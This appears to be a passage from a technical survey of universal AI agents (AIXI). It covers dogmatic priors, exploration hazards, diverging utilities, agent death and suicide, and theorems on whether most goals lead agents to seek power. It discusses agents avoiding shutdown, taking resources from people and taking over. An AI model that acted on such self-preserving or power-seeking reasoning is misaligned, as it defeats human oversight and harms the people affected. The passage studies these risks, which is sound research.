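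Experience never changes this. As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary expectations assign the same probabilities to what it perceives, so their relative weights stay fixed. The agent could find out which is right only by releasing a medicine, and it has already calculated that the test is not worth the risk.

Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for every computable policy and every positive $\varepsilon$. Under that prior, following the policy is the only optimal action as long as the agent would ordinarily expect it to yield more than $\varepsilon$. If the expected yield falls below that level, the agent has little to lose and may deviate from the policy. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does no better,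 although random guessing would get half of the bits right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because it ignores punishment in later steps.

A dogmatic prior need not be very contrived. Leike and Hutter found that the dogmatic computer can run any ordinary program with only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is four bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. To simulate the dogmatic computer, an ordinary one needs a description of it, including the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$, and this description is short if the dogma is simple.

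The proof relies on a single environment that contains the whole universal average. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), removed this requirement by pairing each environment with a second environment and giving the second far more weight. The second environment behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but penalizes any departure.

Leike and Hutter also built an indifference prior, for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program for their modified computer begins with a secret key of $m$ bits, which the computer uses to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. With two possible actions, a key bit of 1 swaps the agent's action for the other, and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. All keys have equal weight, so each action is equally likely to become either one. The agent therefore expects the same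 result from every policy, which makes every policy optimal. An agent with a friendliness objective and this prior would have no reason to prefer helping people to harming them. The construction is more artificial than the dogmatic prior, since an agent that lives for 1,000 cycles needs a computer with no programs shorter than about 1,000 bits.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg-Hutter intelligence weights environments by their simplicity, so it also depends on the choice of computer. AIXI gets the highest score only if the test and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. If the tester changes the test's prior instead, ordinary AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. With a suitable test prior, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close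 to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy meets Hutter's earlier minimum requirement, Pareto optimality, in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy were not Pareto optimal. Another policy would then do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Even a policy of attacking people at every opportunity is Pareto optimal, so meeting the requirement is no evidence in an agent's favour.

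AIXI is still optimal under its own prior, but Leike and Hutter concluded that none of its known optimality properties was both meaningful and independent of the choice of computer. They called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

This matters for friendliness because two optimal agents with the same goal can treat people very differently. In the medicine example, the agent with the original prior releases the medicine because it expects 0.9 from releasing it and 0.3 from withholding it. The dogmatic agent also values health, but it withholds the medicine because it expects releasing it to cause a catastrophe. Someone watching the dogmatic agent might conclude that it did not care about patients and try to correct its goal, when the problem is its prior.

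The chosen policy could also be a harmful one, such as confining everyone to hospital. A good goal does little to limit the damage, because the agent abandons the policy only when it expects results below $\varepsilon$, which can be very small. Leike and Hutter proved that bad priors exist, but they did not prove that designers are likely to choose one.

### The search for a natural prior

Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal computer that designers could use to exclude those with dogmas built in, though they agreed that their own bad examples look unnatural. In 2010 Markus Müller had tried to rank universal computers by assigning them stable weights based on how briefly they can simulate one another, but he found that no such weights exist. Designers could instead require short translations to and from some reference computer, but they would then have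 to justify the choice of reference.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) answers that people can agree on one reference computer, U, and still write programs in whatever language they prefer, then translate them. If U is chosen to keep the translation overhead small, the paper argues, "the specific choice of U matters little". That is a reasonable answer for the limits on prediction error that the paper studies. But for an agent that must choose its own experience, agreeing on U makes results comparable without showing that the agreed prior is free of dogma, and a few bits can be enough to make a prior dogmatic.

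Another idea is to average over all universal computers instead of choosing one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied a predictor that does this and updates its weights on the computers as it receives more data. Young proved that such averages produce the same class of priors as single universal computers, so the designer must now choose the weights instead of a computer. Young regards this as a partial answer to the search for natural computers, because it implies that any useful definition of "natural" must restrict the weights.

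For prediction, data can make up for a poor choice of prior. Young's predictor has a total excess error of less than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true source. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, the total is under 100 bits, which averages under 0.01 bits per example over 10,000 examples. The dogmatic agent doesn't benefit in this way, because it could collect data for 10,000 years without seeing one result of releasing a medicine.

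### What guaranteed exploration costs

If the trouble is that AIXI avoids informative actions, its designers could make it explore more. An example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) helps show why AIXI stops exploring. An agent can always take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2. A second action may give a reward of 1 forever, either from the start or after an unknown period of giving 0, or it may always give 0. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with values scaled from 0 to 1, trying the second action once at the beginning has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent tries it.

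If the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even though the action might start giving rewards at step 101.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two agents that avoid this. BayesExp, which Lattimore designed, acts like AIXI until the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a threshold, then seeks only information for a while. The threshold falls over time. The other agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were certain to be the true one, and then picks again. In the medicine example, about one pick in eleven would come from the agent's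 ordinary expectations, so it would soon release a medicine and discover that the dogma was false.

Both agents are asymptotically optimal on average in every computable environment, meaning that the average gap between their expected reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero. The best achievable reward is measured from the agent's present position, so an agent in an inescapable pit, where no action earns any reward, is acting optimally even if it could have avoided the pit. Leike and Hutter pointed out this weakness, and added that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous.

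Cohen and colleagues formalised the worry as a theorem. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every computable environment must keep trying every course of action that a program could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it permanently stopped trying one of them in one of those situations, some computable environment would match everything the agent had seen but give the maximum reward for ever if the agent tried once more. The agent would fall short in that environment, so it would not be optimal everywhere.

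If each attempt carries at least some fixed chance of disaster, disaster will eventually happen. With a 1% chance per attempt, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. By the theorem, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. For the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues say this means the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". They compare an incapacitated agent to a psychiatric patient who is not allowed a pen, because an advanced agent that cannot find any way to destroy itself must have lost a lot of ordinary ability. The theorem also applies to disasters for people, so an agent that keeps having opportunities to cause an epidemic will eventually cause one.

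The result assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields nearly maximal rewards for ever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. It also doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. Agents that satisfy the average version of the guarantee suffer a similar disaster if the dangerous opportunities keep occurring often enough.

Cohen and colleagues regard AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. One of them recalls, for example, wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. They proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor, instead of one that is optimal in every environment.

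If a designer relies on the prior, the agent may hold a false belief forever. If the designer instead insists that the agent correct every possible false belief, the agent must also test true ones, including the belief that some actions kill. More intelligence does not remove this conflict, because the theorem applies even to agents with unlimited computing power.

### When the expected utility does not exist

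The numbers in a utility function can cause problems even with a sensible prior. An agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes because it multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results. Peter de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that this sum may not converge.

Suppose utility is the number of happy people the agent will see reported, and one of the agent's hypotheses is that pressing a button leads to 10^(10^10) happy people. Writing that number takes ten characters, or about 80 bits, which reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about $10^{24}$. But the number has ten billion digits, so its product with the weight is still enormous. Slightly longer programs describe far larger numbers, and the expected-utility sum has no largest term. The greatest number that a program of limited length can print grows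 faster, as the limit rises, than any computable function, so it grows faster than the weights shrink. De Blanc proved that infinitely many terms of the sum are at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum does not converge.

The 2007 proof concerns a single choice with a numerical result. De Blanc (2009) extended it, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, in a way that a program can detect, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot rank any two policies, even one that cures a disease and one that spreads it.

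De Blanc considered four ways to avoid the problem. The utility function could depend on something other than percepts. The theorem would then not apply, but this would not guarantee a finite result. The utility function could also be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer environments. De Blanc thought the simplest solution was to give utility an upper and a lower limit. AIXI avoids the problem this way, because its rewards have limits and it either discounts them or has a finite lifetime.

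Designers who limit an agent's utility must also decide how quickly utility approaches the limit. Suppose an agent can secure 10 billion good lives for certain, or take an even chance of 30 billion or none. If $n$ is the number of good lives in billions, the functions $n/(n+10)$ and $n/(n+100)$ both always increase but never reach 1. The first gives the certain option 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so the agent takes the certain option. The second gives the certain option about 0.09 and the gamble about 0.12, so the agent gambles. Both functions rank more good lives as better, so people who agreed completely about which futures are best could still build agents that took very different risks.

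### Adding a constant to every reward

Moving the zero point of the scale can change which policy is best if some policies end the agent's life sooner. When designers add the same amount to the reward at every step, the agent collects that amount fewer times under those policies. Otherwise, each policy's total normally rises by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

AIXI's prior includes programs that eventually stop producing percepts, because no general method can weed them all out. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. After some action, it might give one percept a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed interpreting the missing probability, here 0.2, as the agent's estimate of its chance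 of dying. This is a natural meaning of death for such an agent, because it takes no further action once it stops receiving percepts.

Martin and colleagues proved that an agent which maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The designer doesn't have to specify that zero, because it follows from adding up only the rewards the agent receives. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. They also proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided that no reward is negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative and such a fatal action exists, the agent takes it.

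Wyeth and Hutter's paper on general utility functions for AIXI contains an example in which the stakes are less extreme. At each step, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but has a one-half chance of ending the agent's life before the payment arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth

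$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of still being alive to receive payment $t$, so that policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The agent chooses action 1. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the reward becomes −2 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. The same calculation then gives −2 for action 1 and −1/3 for action 2, so the agent chooses action 2, which will probably soon kill it.

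Subtracting any amount greater than 0.5 from every reward reverses the choice, even if the rewards stay positive. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, for example, action 1 is worth 0.4 and action 2 about 0.47. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the choice.

A team could easily make this mistake with a friendliness objective. It might score each day from 0 for terrible to 1 for excellent, or count harm and score each day from −1 to 0. Both scales express the same judgment about every day, but the first gives the agent a reason to stay in operation and the second gives it a reason to stop. Stopping would not end the harm to people, but the sum leaves out everything that happens after the agent's last percept. An agent on the second scale could therefore abandon the people it was meant to help and count that as the best result. Designers can also use the scale deliberately.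 In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by having it believe that very large negative rewards are possible.

Martin and colleagues suggested that a suicidal agent might be useful as a tripwire. If its rewards were negative, it would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to define or enforce a limit on its ability. But they acknowledged that such an agent would be dangerous itself and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be hard. Until it destroyed itself, it would also have a reason to overcome anyone who kept it running.

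### Survival as misleading evidence

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying, and its own survival distorts the estimate. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe environment or in one that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. If it survives 20 steps, it lowers the probability of the dangerous environment from 50% to about 11%. It does so even if it is in the dangerous environment, where the next step still has a 10% chance of killing it. Only dying would provide decisive evidence of danger, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

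Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it, since surviving by staying away from a cliff is no evidence that jumping is safe. It becomes convinced that risks are harmless only by taking them and surviving. An agent responsible for people might therefore run dangerous equipment with growing confidence, because it would not have survived any accident that could have shown it the danger.

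### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. When a program stops producing output, the world it describes may have ended for the agent, or the program may have failed to predict what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

On their alternative reading, the missing probability represents complete ignorance. The agent has a family of probability distributions, which divide the missing part among the possible futures in every possible way. It can judge each action by the lowest expected utility that any member of the family gives. This worst-case value is an instance of the Choquet integral, a method of averaging when probabilities do not add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 forever, so the agent behaves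 just as it would on the death reading.

The two readings give different results in Wyeth and Hutter's example, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. After the predictions stop, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 1 at every later step, so action 2 is worth 4/3 and is better than action 1. A third approach, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores programs that have stopped making predictions and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 1, which makes action 2 appear to carry no risk.

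| Treatment of the missing probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1 after subtracting 3 | Action 2 after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Scaled up to a total of 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The choice depends on the zero point only under the death reading. Under the other two, subtracting 3 lowers both values by 3, so the choice stays the same. But both recommend action 2 from the start, which is a bad mistake if the agent really can die. Worst-case reasoning has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below. This is not always possible under the death reading with negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

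Designers who accept the death reading can remove the dependence on the zero point by specifying how good each ending is. Wyeth and Hutter's general version of AIXI has a utility function that assigns a number both to histories that end and to histories that continue forever. If the designers in the example subtract 3 at every step, including the steps after death, action 2 is worth −7/3 and action 1 is worth −2, so the agent chooses the safe action again. A friendliness objective of this kind could also score an agent higher for stopping after it handed its patients to a doctor than for stopping in the middle of an operation.

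Wyeth and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists also covers these functions if they are continuous, which means that even the agent's end changes the utility only slightly if it comes very late. When there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous function also has an upper and a lower limit, so the problem that de Blanc found cannot arise. The proof would not cover an objective that added up human welfare over an endless future with no discount and no upper limit. To use the proof, designers would have to decide how much to discount benefits that are very distant or very large.

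## Whether most goals lead an optimal agent to seek power, 2019 to 2025

Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal agent exists for every continuous utility function. This is an idealised case of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, making an agent more intelligent does not improve its goal, and designers have to get the goal right themselves.

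The choice of goal seems to matter less if agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has switched it off, and it can do more of either with extra money, energy and information. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations who nearly all need to stop for fuel. In this account, the agents threaten people because they are indifferent to them, rather than out of malice.

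If instrumental convergence holds strongly enough, replacing one ordinary goal with another would barely change the danger. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protected its code exactly as a survival agent would, but that case involved only one particular threat. Researchers have since tried to prove results about goals in general.

### Two doors and four end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of whether most goals lead an optimal agent to seek power. Their model is a Markov decision process, which is much simpler than Hutter's framework. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in and how likely each action is to lead to each state. The reward depends only on the state.

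Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Door A leads to one end state, where the agent will stay forever. Door B leads to a hall, from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. Only the reward of the final state counts. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we might treat the four rewards as independent draws from the same distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are behind door B, so door B is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. With 999 end states behind door B, it would be optimal for 99.9%.

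Turner and colleagues defined "most" differently, so that their result would not depend on one distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 is behind door A in 6 of these and behind door B in 18. They call such a set of reassignments an orbit, and they count an action as favoured by "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour it as favour the alternative.

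The proof uses symmetry. If a reward function makes door A strictly better, swapping the reward of its end state with that of a fixed end state behind door B makes door B strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour door A can't outnumber those that favour door B. The argument works because the options behind door B include a relabelled copy of the option behind door A. It doesn't work in reverse because door A leads to only one end state, while door B leads to three.

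### A measure of power

Informally, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Formally, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and averages over possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

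If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the end state behind door A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall behind door B has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Going through door B therefore counts as seeking power, and it is the optimal choice under most reward functions.

The theorem most relevant to safety is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any given state, most reward functions will lead such an agent not to settle there permanently if it could settle elsewhere. These models usually represent being switched off as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others available. If we keep the rules but replace the scoring with an arbitrary reward function,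 avoiding the ghost will usually still be optimal.

The claim that most goals lead an optimal agent to seek power does not follow from the definition of power. Power measures how well an agent could do from a state, on average across goals, which can differ from how many goals favour going to that state. In one small environment in the paper, one first step leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The step to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

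### Decision rules that are not optimal

Trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that a similar counting argument works for non-optimal decision rules as long as they are retargetable. A rule is retargetable if changing its settings can change its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

The main example is a Pac-Man who can end up with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. One rule picks the outcome with the highest utility. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, of which two lead to the ghost and four to fruit. Another rule, which does not maximise anything, takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only on 1, so five of its six settings lead to survival. A "stubborn" rule that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does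 not apply to it.

The paper also shows how strong the tendency is at minimum. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be turned into $n$ settings that lead to the larger set, with no setting counted twice, then in each orbit at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. For the two doors, $n$ is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

Turner and Tadepalli applied this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it leave. A better explorer might find a key in the first room and a sword in another. If it stays because the key gives more reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will usually be more retargetable,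 since people value methods they can direct at many tasks. This would make power-seeking more common as AI improves.

The tendency also depends on what the settings assign value to. Suppose that only one of five first moves avoids death. If the settings assign value to final outcomes, most of them favour survival, because a living player can reach more outcomes. If they assign value to the first move itself, most favour one of the four fatal moves. In both cases most settings favour the larger set of options, which means survival only when the agent's goal is about later outcomes.

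### Empowerment and AIXI

Neither paper is about universal agents. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) tried to make the connection using a different measure of control, called empowerment. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the state that follows. In a fully predictable world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The end state behind door A has an empowerment of 0 bits, and the hall behind door B has about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3.

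Hayashi and Takahashi studied Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI from 2023 that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their central equation is, in simplified form,

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\zeta_i)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own actions. The last term measures the gap between them. Earlier work had proved that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi assume the gap closes as this happens, which would raise variational empowerment to its maximum. They conclude that universal agents seek power partly out of an inner drive for control and not only as a means to reward.

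The equation does not support this conclusion. An agent closes the gap by learning to predict optimal actions accurately in the situations it meets, which does not require moving to situations where it has more control. Suppose an agent's goal favours the end state behind door A. As it learns, its predictions come to match the optimal policy, the gap disappears, and the agent walks through door A to a place where its empowerment is zero. Hayashi and Takahashi also added the gap to Self-AIXI's original rule for choosing actions. They gave it an adjustable weight, and setting that weight to zero restores the original rule.

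Hayashi and Takahashi argue informally for an inner drive. They imagine an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, with equal short-term reward. They argue that an agent that only wants reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeker would choose the region with more actions. But AIXI also considers later reward, so it would already prefer that region if it expected the extra actions to bring more reward later, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results "primarily conceptual" and report no experiments. Their warning that an AI scientist driven only by curiosity might also seek control is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the equation.

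### Goals that nobody draws at random

Counting the reward functions that favour seeking power would predict an agent's behaviour if designers chose its goal at random. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) considers this a serious weakness. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives to these outcomes, most of the results would favour a crime. But his upbringing and moral understanding made such values very unlikely, so he didn't avoid them by luck. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad value functions without making him much more likely to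 have one. In the same way, he argues, a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could still reliably learn that disempowering people is wrong.

His other example replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as more or less the same, but that reply relies on an assumption about what the agent cares about as well as the number of states. Similar assumptions might show that the many states outside shutdown are less different than the count suggests.

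The Dreamland example is a convincing objection to counting states, because the number of states in a model depends partly on how finely someone chose to divide up the world. It is less convincing as an objection to instrumental convergence in general. An agent that wants paperclips can't make them in Dreamland or after being shut down, so it has a reason to avoid both, however the states are counted.

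Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds that this supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep its options open. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

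*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be true for some notions of rationality, but it does not apply to an agent that judges a change of goal by its present utility function, because such an agent rejects the change before making it.

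Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a universal agent, an action promotes the goal to the extent that it raises expected utility. What it means to promote a goal remains an open question for agents with less clearly defined goals.

### From keeping options open to taking over

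Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that are often treated as one in arguments about power. The weakest is that power would help agents with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without trying to obliterate its rivals, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

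Turner and colleagues' theorems are closest to the two weaker claims. They prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open, but only conjecture that optimal agents with a long horizon tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open can make an agent careful. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase immediately, because doing so would reduce its options.

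An optimal agent that cares about people will still take their resources if it gains more utility by using them elsewhere than it loses by taking them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses an earlier model of this trade-off by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The agent in the model moves resources between regions of the universe and adds up the utility of each region. Suppose people live in one region, and the state of that region can change the agent's utility by at most 10. If the agent could gain 11 elsewhere by using resources taken from that region, every optimal plan takes resources from it.

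Thorstad answers that designers would naturally give the human region a large weight, and the same theorem would then imply that the agent brings resources to people. He mentions other ways to resist bad trade-offs, such as limiting the agent's utility or making it risk-averse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that gives the region a large weight will rearrange it to score as highly as possible by its own measure, and people may not want to live in the result. A large weight on human welfare helps only if the utility function describes that welfare correctly.

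In his 2024 paper, Thorstad calls a related difficulty the wise fool problem. Arguments about takeover assume an agent intelligent enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. He notes that existing language models already reproduce many human moral judgments. In the 2026 paper, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that designers don't have to give every AI its goal as a bare formula. AIXI does receive its goal that way, however, and it could predict moral judgments extremely well without giving them any weight. A model's answers in conversation may also differ from what it does when it has a task and the means to act.

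### How far the argument extends

The theorems also assume that the agent knows what is behind each door, but a universal agent has to rely on its prior. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to door B being a trap where the reward is 0 forever. If the four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, door B is optimal for a fraction $\tfrac34(1-q)$ of reward functions. Once $q$ exceeds one third, door A is optimal for most reward functions. A dogmatic prior could make almost any route to power look like a trap, so the theorems do not extend to AIXI without assumptions about its beliefs.

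Turner and colleagues raise a similar issue about limited ability. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket to buy. They define a version of power that depends on the policies an agent can find. By this measure, an agent that knows only some of its options may gain power by moving to a state where an optimal agent would have less power.

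In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence without relying on rewards attached to states. He represents the future as a decision tree that ends in a finite set of outcomes. Each strategy the agent can choose gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney treats its utility function as random, under weak assumptions: no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility, no kind of utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

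Tarsney proved that if one branch offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch improves on the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might for an agent that could put it to any use, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive usually leads to the larger branch, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also leads there, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

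Real choices usually close some options while opening others, and Tarsney showed that such choices can't all be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives each of the rest a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that is content with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the first branch, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second branch, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which branch gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

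The problem disappears if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because no utility function ranks any other position higher. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. An agent might still not seek it if its present prospects were already very good or if failure would be bad enough. Instrumental convergence is much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where no agent can hope to control everything.

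Even absolute power doesn't have to harm other people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but would defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. An agent with a mistaken friendliness objective could easily end up in this kind of conflict with the people who want to correct it.

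### One good goal among many bad ones

A result about most goals does not show that any particular goal will fail. If a friendliness objective gives its highest value to the end state behind door A, the optimal agent goes through door A, even if 999 of every 1,000 shuffled versions of the objective would send it through door B. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that a correct friendliness objective would lead to a takeover. An agent with such an objective might seek power only where this really was good for people.

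The theorems do help to explain how a small error could matter. Suppose that the best outcome for people is behind door A, and that every outcome behind door B requires taking control from them. The designers' utility function is almost right, with only a 1% chance that it wrongly values any given outcome behind door B above the best one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 3% with three outcomes behind door B, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. An optimal agent will act on such an error, because it chooses the outcome with the highest value. Optimising a slightly wrong measure can also do harm in other ways, but here the harm comes from the number of options that power makes available.

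Thorstad and his opponents disagree mainly about whether an agent's errors are independent. If an agent judges crimes by a general understanding that harming people is wrong, its errors are not independent, and a longer list of crimes adds little risk. But if its values come from a separate estimate for each kind of outcome, every new kind is another chance to go wrong. Theorems about shuffled rewards cannot settle which description fits an actual agent. Tarsney does not claim that designers will find it hard to give AI good goals, but points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

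### Every policy is optimal for some goal

The opposite worry is that optimality predicts too little. Take any policy $\pi$, such as turning in circles forever, and define the utility of a history as

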